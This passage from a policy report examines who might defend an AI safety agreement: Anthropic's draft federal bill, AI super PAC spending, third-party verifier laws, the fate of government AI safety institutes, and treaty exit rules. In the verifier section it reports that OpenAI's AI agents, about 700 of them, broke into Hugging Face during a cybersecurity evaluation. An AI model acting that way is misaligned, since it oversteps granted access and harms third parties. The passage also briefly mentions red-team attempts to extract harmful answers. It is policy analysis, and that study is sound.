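| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Required, but evaluators can certify themselves | Similar to the FRONTIER Act, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

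Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. The draft would displace all three state laws and never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim also says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including in its provisions on company security, on models that escape their developers' control and on AI systems that do AI research.

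An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. Amodei's November essay then proposed limits on how fast developers could advance, which went further than the draft.

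The episode is important because Anthropic had done more than any other leading developer to support state regulation, including endorsing SB 53 before California passed it. Yet its own draft would have replaced SB 53 with a federal law that Hashim considers weaker than the main bill before Congress. Hashim thinks Anthropic did this because the Trump administration had targeted it and it wanted protection from officials who might abuse their powers. If so, Anthropic could still sincerely want stricter rules on everyone while fearing the government that would enforce them. DuPont had little reason for such fear in 1987.

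This fear could also lead companies to oppose an international agreement. If the agreement gave a government wide discretion over which models to block, even companies that wanted their rivals to be careful might oppose it. Narrower powers and a right of appeal would reassure them, but would also slow the government's response in an emergency.

### What the companies spent on elections

Spending on the 2026 congressional elections is further evidence of what companies want, because it shows how much they will pay. Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

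The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

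Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores still came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation. Anthropic and the other donors to Public First met this report's definition of a defender, because they spent heavily to protect a lawmaker who had regulated the AI industry.

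Leading the Future did no better in its biggest general election contest. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A week earlier, Sledge (2026) had reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

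These results are weak evidence that voters will protect AI safety laws. Most Republicans backed by either network lost in a year when Democrats won control of Congress, so party probably mattered more than AI. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills or noise rather than AI safety. Still, the industry's spending did not stop politicians from taking up the subject, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after starting with around $100 million, though its donors can easily replace that money before 2028.

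### Are companies writing the rules for themselves?

An agreement that relies on companies to defend it may have to give them what they want. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. A company that can afford a large legal department may welcome a rule that a smaller rival can't afford to follow. In a related argument, Karpf objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, though he favours regulation because he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse.

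Privacy law shows that compliance can favour large companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018, websites cut the number of suppliers they used for European visitors by 15%. Although the regulation applied to suppliers of every size, websites were more likely to drop small ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

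The American frontier AI laws are less open to this objection because of their revenue thresholds. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write a framework, a cost their smaller rivals avoid. By contrast, if every developer needed a licence to train a powerful model, and getting one took a year and cost $50 million, the largest developers could easily pay for it and might face fewer competitors afterwards.

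Companies can also capture rules by making them weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasised the wrong goals. Fifteen of them mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, and 13 mentioned lobbying. Interviews with 17 people can't show how often capture happens, but they suggest where to look for it. On this view, the worrying feature of Anthropic's draft is that only Congress could tighten it.

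The usual reply to the capture objection is that governments need the companies' knowledge and consent. Chemical companies found the Chemical Weapons Convention easier to accept because they had helped write its inspection rules. A rule can also make money for a company and still protect the public, as DuPont's support for the ozone treaty showed.

However, DuPont later used its influence to keep its own HCFCs on the market longer, so the reply holds only if someone else can tighten the rules over the company's objections. The Montreal Protocol's reviews take place every four years, but an AI agreement would need them more often because AI changes much faster. The reviewers would also need information from outside the companies, which now know far more about their unreleased models than anyone else does.

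### Is there a safer product to sell?

AI safety has no equivalent yet of DuPont's CFC substitutes, which needed a treaty to keep cheaper CFCs off the market. Careful and careless developers sell much the same product, and customers often can't tell which developer tested its model more thoroughly. None of the three state laws keeps careless developers' models off the market.

Amodei's race to the top may not fill this gap. He reports that customers and job applicants sometimes favour a company for its safety practices, but if customers will pay more for a safer model whatever the law requires, its developer doesn't depend on the law, just as the solvent firm doesn't depend on the ban if its substitute sells equally well without it. The developer would depend on the law only if some customers preferred the riskier model when they were free to buy it, perhaps because it was cheaper or refused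 fewer requests.

A rule restricting which models buyers can use could create that kind of dependence. Suppose governments, banks and hospitals could use only models that had passed a demanding safety test. A developer that designed its models to pass would have a protected market, and repeal would expose it to cheaper competitors. Buyers would pay higher prices, and developers whose models failed would lobby against the rule. The first developers to pass might also capture the testing process, because they would want a test that later ones found hard.

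A developer might also gain from an agreement that required safety methods that slow a model down or make it less capable, a loss researchers call an "alignment tax". For example, a developer might be able to build a model whose reasoning people can check more easily, but which solves fewer problems. Few customers would choose it while a less transparent model was on sale. If an agreement required all powerful models to be that easy to check, a developer that had found a way to do this with little loss of performance would have an advantage over its competitors and a reason to defend the agreement. Developers may be neglecting some safety methods because they don't expect such a rule, much as DuPont neglected CFC substitutes until it expected regulation.

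If such a method became cheap enough, developers would use it without a rule, and the agreement would no longer need defenders to keep it in use. The same happened when electronics manufacturers gave up CFC solvents. The outcome would be less secure for AI, because a method that makes one generation of models safe may fail on the next, whereas circuit boards still need the same kind of cleaning ten years later.

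## Could the people who test AI systems defend a safety agreement?

An agreement that required safety tests for each new generation of AI models would bring regular work to the people who do the testing, whether at private testing organisations, government institutes or universities. They would have a reason to defend the agreement, provided that their work depended on it and the companies they test did not control their income.

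### Private testers

In September 2026 California created an official status for private organisations that check AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, and the first, SB 813, covers independent verification organisations, or verifiers. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish the criteria for choosing them. Applicants must explain how they would measure a model's risks, and the agency must consider their technical skill and how they handle conflicts of interest. Approved verifiers will report every year on their methods and any changes in their funding. The second law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from doing the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

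Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a requirement, which may help explain why the state Senate approved the final version by 37 votes to 0. Early drafts gave developers a reason to pay for an audit voluntarily, because certification would have protected them in court. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes this protection as civil immunity. Another draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence.

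Illinois has created some of the demand for audits that California did not. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that an Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers to have an outside audit every year. Two federal proposals would create more demand. Under the draft Great American AI Act, verifiers would have judged whether every developer with revenue above $500 million had a good enough safety framework and whether it followed that framework.

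The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates these two jobs. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its framework. One that had spent at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Both requirements would apply only to developers that also met a revenue test. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

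| Law or proposal | Must developers hire an outside checker? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | Signed in September 2026 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, the largest developers, every year | Signed in July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, developers with revenue above $500 million | Published in June 2026, never passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, yearly audits for large developers and continuing checks for the very largest | Sent to committee in July 2026 |

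LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. Unless the bill passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Under California's law and the federal proposals, developers would hire the organisations that check them. SB 813 lets verifiers charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for its yearly audits and also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other.

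If the law required AI companies to buy safety checks, verifiers would have income that depends on the rules, which most AI companies lack. Financial auditing is a precedent. US law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s, and accounting firms would lose a great deal if Congress dropped the requirement. But an auditor can want audits to be compulsory without wanting them to be strict. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect auditors. In 2025 the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act would have abolished that board. The board survived because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the proposal did not qualify for the special budget procedure being used to pass the bill. Audit firms had much less to lose from this proposal than from a repeal of compulsory audits, because companies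 would still have had to hire them.

Verifiers might earn money even where the law makes checks optional. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because courts could consider whether a developer had passed an audit, so companies might feel obliged to buy one. That pressure would give verifiers customers. The association's members include OpenAI, which nevertheless supported both California laws.

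The idea already has an organised supporter in Fathom, a non-profit group that the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names as the source of the bill. Fathom also welcomed the FRONTIER Act, and its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that competing verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. But competition will improve the checks only if developers want good ones, because a developer that wants an easy approval can look for the least demanding verifier.

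### Can verifiers be independent of the companies that pay them?

The investigation of a hacking incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is for even a well-regarded tester to be independent. OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. METR used them on a model from the same family as those in the attack. It therefore depended on OpenAI for both its computing and its main tool, and that tool might overlook misconduct by closely related models.

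There is no sign that the credits led to a favourable result. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, a finding that reflected poorly on OpenAI. But METR is a charity that had chosen to investigate. A business that relies on clients renewing their contracts would be under more pressure to please them.

Suppose a verifier has four clients, each worth $10 million a year, and finds a serious fault in one client's safeguards. If it reports the fault, there is a 50% chance that the client will switch to another verifier, so reporting costs it $5 million on average. If it keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that the government will find out and revoke its licence, which would cost it all $40 million, so keeping quiet costs it $2 million on average. A verifier that cared only about money would keep quiet. The government could change this by raising the chance of discovery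 above 12.5%, so that keeping quiet would cost more than $5 million on average. It could also stop clients from choosing their verifiers, so that reporting a fault would cost the verifier nothing.

The FRONTIER Act mostly takes the first approach. The government could order a new assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had pointed out the problem and the developer had ignored it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But people harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for wilful misconduct, so nearly all the pressure to be honest would come from the licensing agency.

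The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the second approach. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, and industry fees would help pay for the system. But the fees would be opt-in, so the developers with the most to hide could decline to join.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests this approach can work. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories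 they audited cut pollution.

AI models are harder to check than chimneys, where a second inspector can measure the same smoke. Designing AI tests that reliably measure what the assessor wants to know remains "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Two honest verifiers could therefore disagree about a model, so it would be hard to prove that either had been too lenient.

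Assigning verifiers centrally would also make them more willing to campaign for the law. A verifier that finds its own clients has to stay on good terms with them, so it would hesitate to campaign for a law they opposed. If the government assigned its work and a central fund paid for it, the verifier could campaign freely, and it would have a reason to, because it would lose all its business if the law ended.

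Compulsory checks would meet some of the five conditions set out earlier. Verifiers' income would depend on the rule, they would know exactly what they stood to lose, and they would be few enough to organise easily, perhaps through the bodies that license them. Their access is less certain. SB 813 requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and the agency must consult verifiers "as appropriate", but consultation with a state agency would not protect against a hostile president.

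Timing is the biggest problem, because the testing industry barely exists. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, the agency would have six months to write licensing rules. The largest developers would have a year after the first licence to hire a verifier, so they might not have to hire one until 2029, after the next president had taken office. The yearly audits would begin sooner, within a year of the Act becoming law, so ordinary auditors could have a stake in the Act before the 2028 election.

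### The US institute from 2023 to 2026

Government testers already exist, and they have survived one change to a hostile administration. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at Joe Biden's direction. It tested models and wrote voluntary guidance, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before release. But its budget was small, about $10 million. It also had no statute of its own, so a new administration could close it without asking Congress.

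Its supporters tried to fix that before the 2024 election. Committees in both houses of Congress approved bills to establish the institute in law. In October more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to pass a bill by the end of the year. Congress did not, and the institute was still not established in law when Donald Trump took office in January 2025.

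In February, reports of planned staff cuts suggested that the institute might lose most of its employees. Many were recent hires on probation, who were the easiest to dismiss. Fortune (2025) quotes Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, saying that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. By March, the institute had escaped the cuts. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) attributes this to objections in Congress, general support from the technology industry and the technical expertise of the staff. One of the companies working with the institute was xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, was leading the government's cost-cutting campaign.

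This is the closest thing so far to a case of defenders saving an AI safety body. The threat seems to have been real, people with influence over the administration supported the institute, and most of it survived. But Axios gives three reasons for its survival without saying how much each mattered. The administration may also have spared the institute because it wanted people who could test the security of AI models.

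The AI Safety Institute had to take on a new mission to survive. In May 2025, officials planned to rename it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership and leave its responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). In June they chose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026).

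The testing nevertheless expanded. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan. CAISI, which the administration had nearly gutted 15 months earlier, now had access to unreleased models from five of the leading companies. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the expansion as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails.

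CAISI was losing its independence at the same time. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In June the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while officials carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

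By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the Associated Press found that staff had been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

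### What did the institute's supporters preserve?

The institute's supporters preserved the organisation, its expertise and much of its access to new AI models, but not its freedom to tell the public what it found. This matters for an international agreement because, in Dai's model, compliance depends on voters and other governments learning when a country breaks its promise. A center that reports only to the White House can warn the president that an AI model is dangerous, but nobody else will know if the president ignores the warning.

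Being closer to the White House could still make the testers more influential, because the people who decide whether to act on a test result now see it directly. Supporters of merging the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into the State Department made a similar argument in the 1990s. Without published reports, though, outsiders cannot tell whether the center has gained or lost influence.

Companies also had reasons to support the institute that had little to do with a binding agreement. Its tests were voluntary and could not block a release. A developer got expert help in finding security flaws and could tell customers that the government had examined its model. Companies that welcome free testing may well oppose the institute if it gains the power to block releases.

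The Great American AI Act draft would have given the center a permanent legal basis and made it responsible for licensing verifiers. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from verifiers and large developers. The center's existing appropriation is $15 million, according to the same office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026). The licensing fees would have made part of the center's income depend on the safety rules for the first time.

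The FRONTIER Act dropped that plan. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no section establishing the center, and the bill gives the licensing powers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so verifiers would answer to a regulator chosen by a member of the president's cabinet. The Federation of American Scientists, which also wants private auditors, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for Congress to protect federal agencies from presidential influence.

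Of the five conditions, the center best meets knowledge and access. Its staff would be among the first to notice if the government stopped enforcing a safety agreement, and they work with the officials who would make that decision. But their salaries do not yet depend on any agreement, and federal employees cannot campaign in public against their own administration. They need outside allies, and a $15 million budget can fund few of them. The program that won over the nuclear weapons laboratories was planned to cost about 300 times as much a year. The center's timing is better than the verifiers' because it already exists, but its first three years show how much can change before there is a treaty for it to defend.

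### Institutes in Britain and China

Britain's institute has kept more of its original strength. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in November 2023, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. Its budget of about £66 million a year is more than five times the American center's. It has also built a group of clients, as successful agencies tend to do. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control, and the scientists who receive those grants would have reason to object if a later government closed the institute.

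But in February 2025, with no change of government, British ministers renamed their institute the AI Security Institute and turned it towards crime and national security. No statute prevented this. Labour had said in 2024 that it would give the institute a legal basis, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute has survived one change of government, which is some evidence that it can last, but both governments wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. A government that did not could close it as quickly as Theresa May closed the energy and climate department.

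China's counterpart, launched in February 2025, is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing universities, laboratories and state-backed think tanks that includes Tsinghua University. It began mainly as a way for China to take part in international discussions and did not have a large testing staff of its own. Its members already have money and government contacts, so they do not depend on the association. That makes them more secure than the American center's staff but gives them less reason to defend an agreement. If they did defend one, they would probably do so through the ministries that fund them.

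An agreement between the United States and China could change this by giving the Chinese members official work, such as joint tests or inspections. A ministry that ran the inspections might then defend its role. But the American center's loss of independence could weaken such an agreement abroad, because Chinese officials would find it harder to trust test results that had passed through the White House.

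### The international network

An international network of AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have run joint tests and compared methods. Membership gives an institute a modest argument against being closed, since its government would lose a say in how other countries test AI.

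The argument is modest because members lose so little by leaving. The network is not based on a treaty, and its members have no duty to fund it or act on its findings. The Trump administration left the American institute out of its delegation to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China, whose developers any serious agreement would have to cover, is not a member. The draft Great American AI Act would have created separate American-led coalitions on AI standards and also excluded China from those, unless the US trade representative certified that China complied with WTO rules.

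In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. All three bodies kept testing advanced models, which matters more than what they are called. But the changes show how easily a body without a legal mandate can adapt to new political leaders, and a defender of an agreement would have to resist adapting in this way.

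### What could an agreement offer researchers?

An agreement could give researchers money, access to AI models and careers, but only some of these benefits would depend on its safety rules. The Great American AI Act draft included a national computing resource for researchers, scholarships, testing facilities and prizes for research on topics such as how models reach their answers. Researchers would want all of these even if Congress removed the safety rules, just as the weapons laboratories valued their supercomputers with or without a test ban.

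Access to models is more likely to give testers a reason to defend an agreement. Developers decide which outsiders may study their systems closely, and their terms of service often let them suspend anyone who looks for flaws without permission. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking companies to promise not to punish such work. If an agreement gave qualified researchers a legal right of access, a field of research could come to depend on it. Those researchers would then lose their data, and perhaps their jobs, if a government withdrew.

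Official roles could have a similar effect. Stan reports that in June 2026 the European Union appointed 60 independent experts to the scientific panel that advises on enforcing its AI Act. Such posts give respected scientists a personal interest in the law and give officials a reason to listen to them. But 60 part-time advisers are a small constituency, and most would keep their university jobs if the EU repealed the Act.

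### Have scientists sustained earlier agreements?

The best evidence that an agreement can turn scientists into its defenders comes from the Mediterranean. In *Do Regimes Matter?*, Peter Haas (1989) studied the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1970s agreement among the surrounding countries to reduce pollution in the sea. The United Nations gave marine scientists equipment, training and a role in monitoring. Some of them then gained influence in their own governments and argued for complying with the plan, and later for strengthening it. Haas concludes that the agreement itself gave these experts power. Studies of this kind cannot easily show what governments would have done without the scientists, especially since cleaner beaches also suited the tourist industry.

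Seismologists had less success with the nuclear test ban. From about 1960 the US government spent heavily on seismology to detect underground explosions. In October 1999 the country's leading geophysical and seismological societies said the planned monitoring system could verify compliance with the test ban treaty, but the Senate rejected the treaty that month. The seismologists were well informed and organised, but no senator expected to lose an election by ignoring them. Their funding was also safe, because the United States would want to detect foreign tests whether or not it joined the treaty.

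Scientists can also turn against rules that restrict their own work. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in 1975, biologists agreed on strict precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different species. Two years later, members of Congress proposed bills to make such precautions law. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and they failed. The government relaxed its own guidelines over the next few years. The biologists had good scientific reasons to object, since the risks looked smaller than they had feared, but they also stood to benefit from looser rules. AI researchers could also oppose an agreement that limited how large a model they could train.

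### How dependence on AI companies weakens researchers

Many of the people who best understand advanced AI work for the companies that an agreement would restrict. Their pay often includes shares, which could lose value if a treaty slowed their employer. OpenAI also used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024, after the press reported it. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risks without retaliation.

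A law could give these employees some protection. The draft Great American AI Act would have entitled workers who suffered retaliation to get their jobs back and receive twice the pay they had lost. But it covered only people who reported violations of federal AI law, so it would not have protected an employee who warned about a danger that no law addressed.

Researchers outside the companies are freer to speak but not fully independent. University scientists often rely on developers for access and free computing, as METR did in its inquiry. Non-profit groups depend on a few donors, some of whom have invested in the industry. Jaan Tallinn, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, also led an early investment in Anthropic.

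Developers also depend on their staff, because they compete fiercely for skilled people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The board reinstated him within days. Few groups of workers have had such power over their employer, but they used it to restore Altman, whose removal also threatened the value of their shares. Researchers might likewise threaten to leave unless a developer supported a safety agreement, though they would probably be acting against their own financial interest. They would also lose this power if AI systems took over more of their work.

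Researchers meet some of the five conditions. They are better informed than almost anyone about whether a government is keeping its promises on AI, and officials already ask for their advice. But they are poorly organised, because AI research, unlike medicine, has no professional body that can license its members or take away their right to practise. Their income also depends far more on AI than on AI safety rules. They have a clear advantage over verifiers in timing, since thousands of researchers are already at work and could defend an agreement from the day it was signed.

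## Should an AI safety agreement be made hard to leave?

Verifiers, institute staff and researchers might help keep an AI safety agreement in force, but that is desirable only if the agreement is worth keeping. Negotiators can make leaving harder by writing long notice periods or penalties into the text, or by giving domestic organisations a stake in the rules. Either approach makes the agreement more credible to other countries, but also makes mistakes in it harder to correct.

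### The case for a promise that lasts

A government has little reason to hold back its own AI developers if it expects its rival's next government to leave the agreement. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this the "type shift" problem. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Even a sincere promise may not reassure them, because new leaders may have different goals, and current leaders' goals may change once they have more power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives Donald Trump's cancellation of Joe Biden's executive order on AI as an example of how quickly policy can change.

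Suppose a country values ten years of mutual restraint at 100, an immediate race at 0, and being caught unprepared when its rival leaves at −150. If *p* is the chance that the rival leaves, restraint is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 150 × *p*, or 100 − 250*p*. This beats racing only if *p* is below 40%. Groups in the rival country that defend the agreement lower *p*, while a notice period reduces the loss if the rival leaves. If a year's warning cuts that loss from 150 to 50, restraint is better than racing as long as *p* is below about 67%.

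Doubts about an agreement also discourage people from preparing for it. In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, a review of research on how treaties let members adjust or leave, Helfer points out that governments invest less in complying when they fear their partners will quit. The solvent firm reasoned the same way when it decided whether to convert its plant.

Negotiators have an extra reason to worry about brief withdrawals from an AI agreement. The United States was outside the Paris Agreement for about three and a half months in 2020 and 2021, which made little difference to the climate. A country that was outside an agreement limiting AI training for a few months could return with a model that the other members had agreed not to build.

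### The case against

Many proposals limit the number of computing operations a developer may use to train a model, because inspectors can measure them. But developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run just within a fixed limit would produce a model that would have required 243 times as many operations at the start. If nobody could lower the limit, it would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent. Being unable to raise it might also do harm, because it would go on blocking useful models after researchers had learned to make them safe.

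Defenders could make such a mistake last longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, warns that someone may spend resources to keep an agreement in place after safe and beneficial development becomes possible. Companies that trained strong models before the limit took effect are the most likely to do this, because nobody could legally train a better model and the limit would protect their sales from newer products. They would have a reason to argue that safety research was not ready yet, much as DuPont argued for keeping HCFCs on the market.

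Patell and Guest raise a similar concern about technical commitments. A method for making AI systems' behavior permanent could lock in badly chosen principles as firmly as good ones.

High exit costs may also keep countries from joining. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state that expects to gain power gives up something valuable when it accepts high exit costs. The United States and China may both expect to gain power. If countries join anyway and the rules become too burdensome, Helfer expects widespread violations.

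Formal withdrawal is also fairly rare. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004, and only 191 of the agreements (3.5%) had any. Stricter exit rules would not reduce erosion, and could encourage it by leaving a dissatisfied government with no other way out.

### When should the limits end?

Finke asks what should have to happen before members relax or end an agreement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power used to train a model, that some countries remain outside the agreement, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. Finke also surveyed older treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and none of them states what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. They mainly set out how a single member can leave.

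Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in this order of importance:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when people try to manipulate it.
- **Sovereignty:** whether members keep enough freedom to act on their own judgement.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Precedent:** whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

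Accuracy comes first because Finke assumes that the members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and also expect large economic gains from developing it safely.

| Condition for relaxing or ending the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
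| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members agree on the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A fixed end date for the limits is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safer, and developers could spend the final year preparing to race. If lifting the limits depends on the incident record instead, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. A good record under the limits would also be weak evidence that AI would be safe without them.

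Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but writing a test for it is difficult. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had used the first test as its condition would have relaxed the limits too early.

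Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement that sets up an organisation to propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. A member could also leave after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The notice is short so that members can respond if an outsider starts building a large data centre, since one has been built in as little as four months.

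This plan deals better with outdated rules than with hostile governments. Any five-year period includes a US presidential election, so a new president could decide whether to extend the agreement. That president could refuse an extension, as Trump did with the USMCA, without having to withdraw. Companies would also have less reason to invest in compliance as the end date approached.

### What two draft treaties provide

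The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is much harder to leave. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models used in 2025, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Members would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in facilities open to inspectors.

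The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would have no end date. A member could leave after extraordinary events with a year's notice, but would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the rules on giving up equipment go beyond the precedents they could readily find.

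The details would be easier to change. A technical body could change the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto any change. These vetoes would protect the limits from being relaxed hastily but could delay tightening them when necessary.

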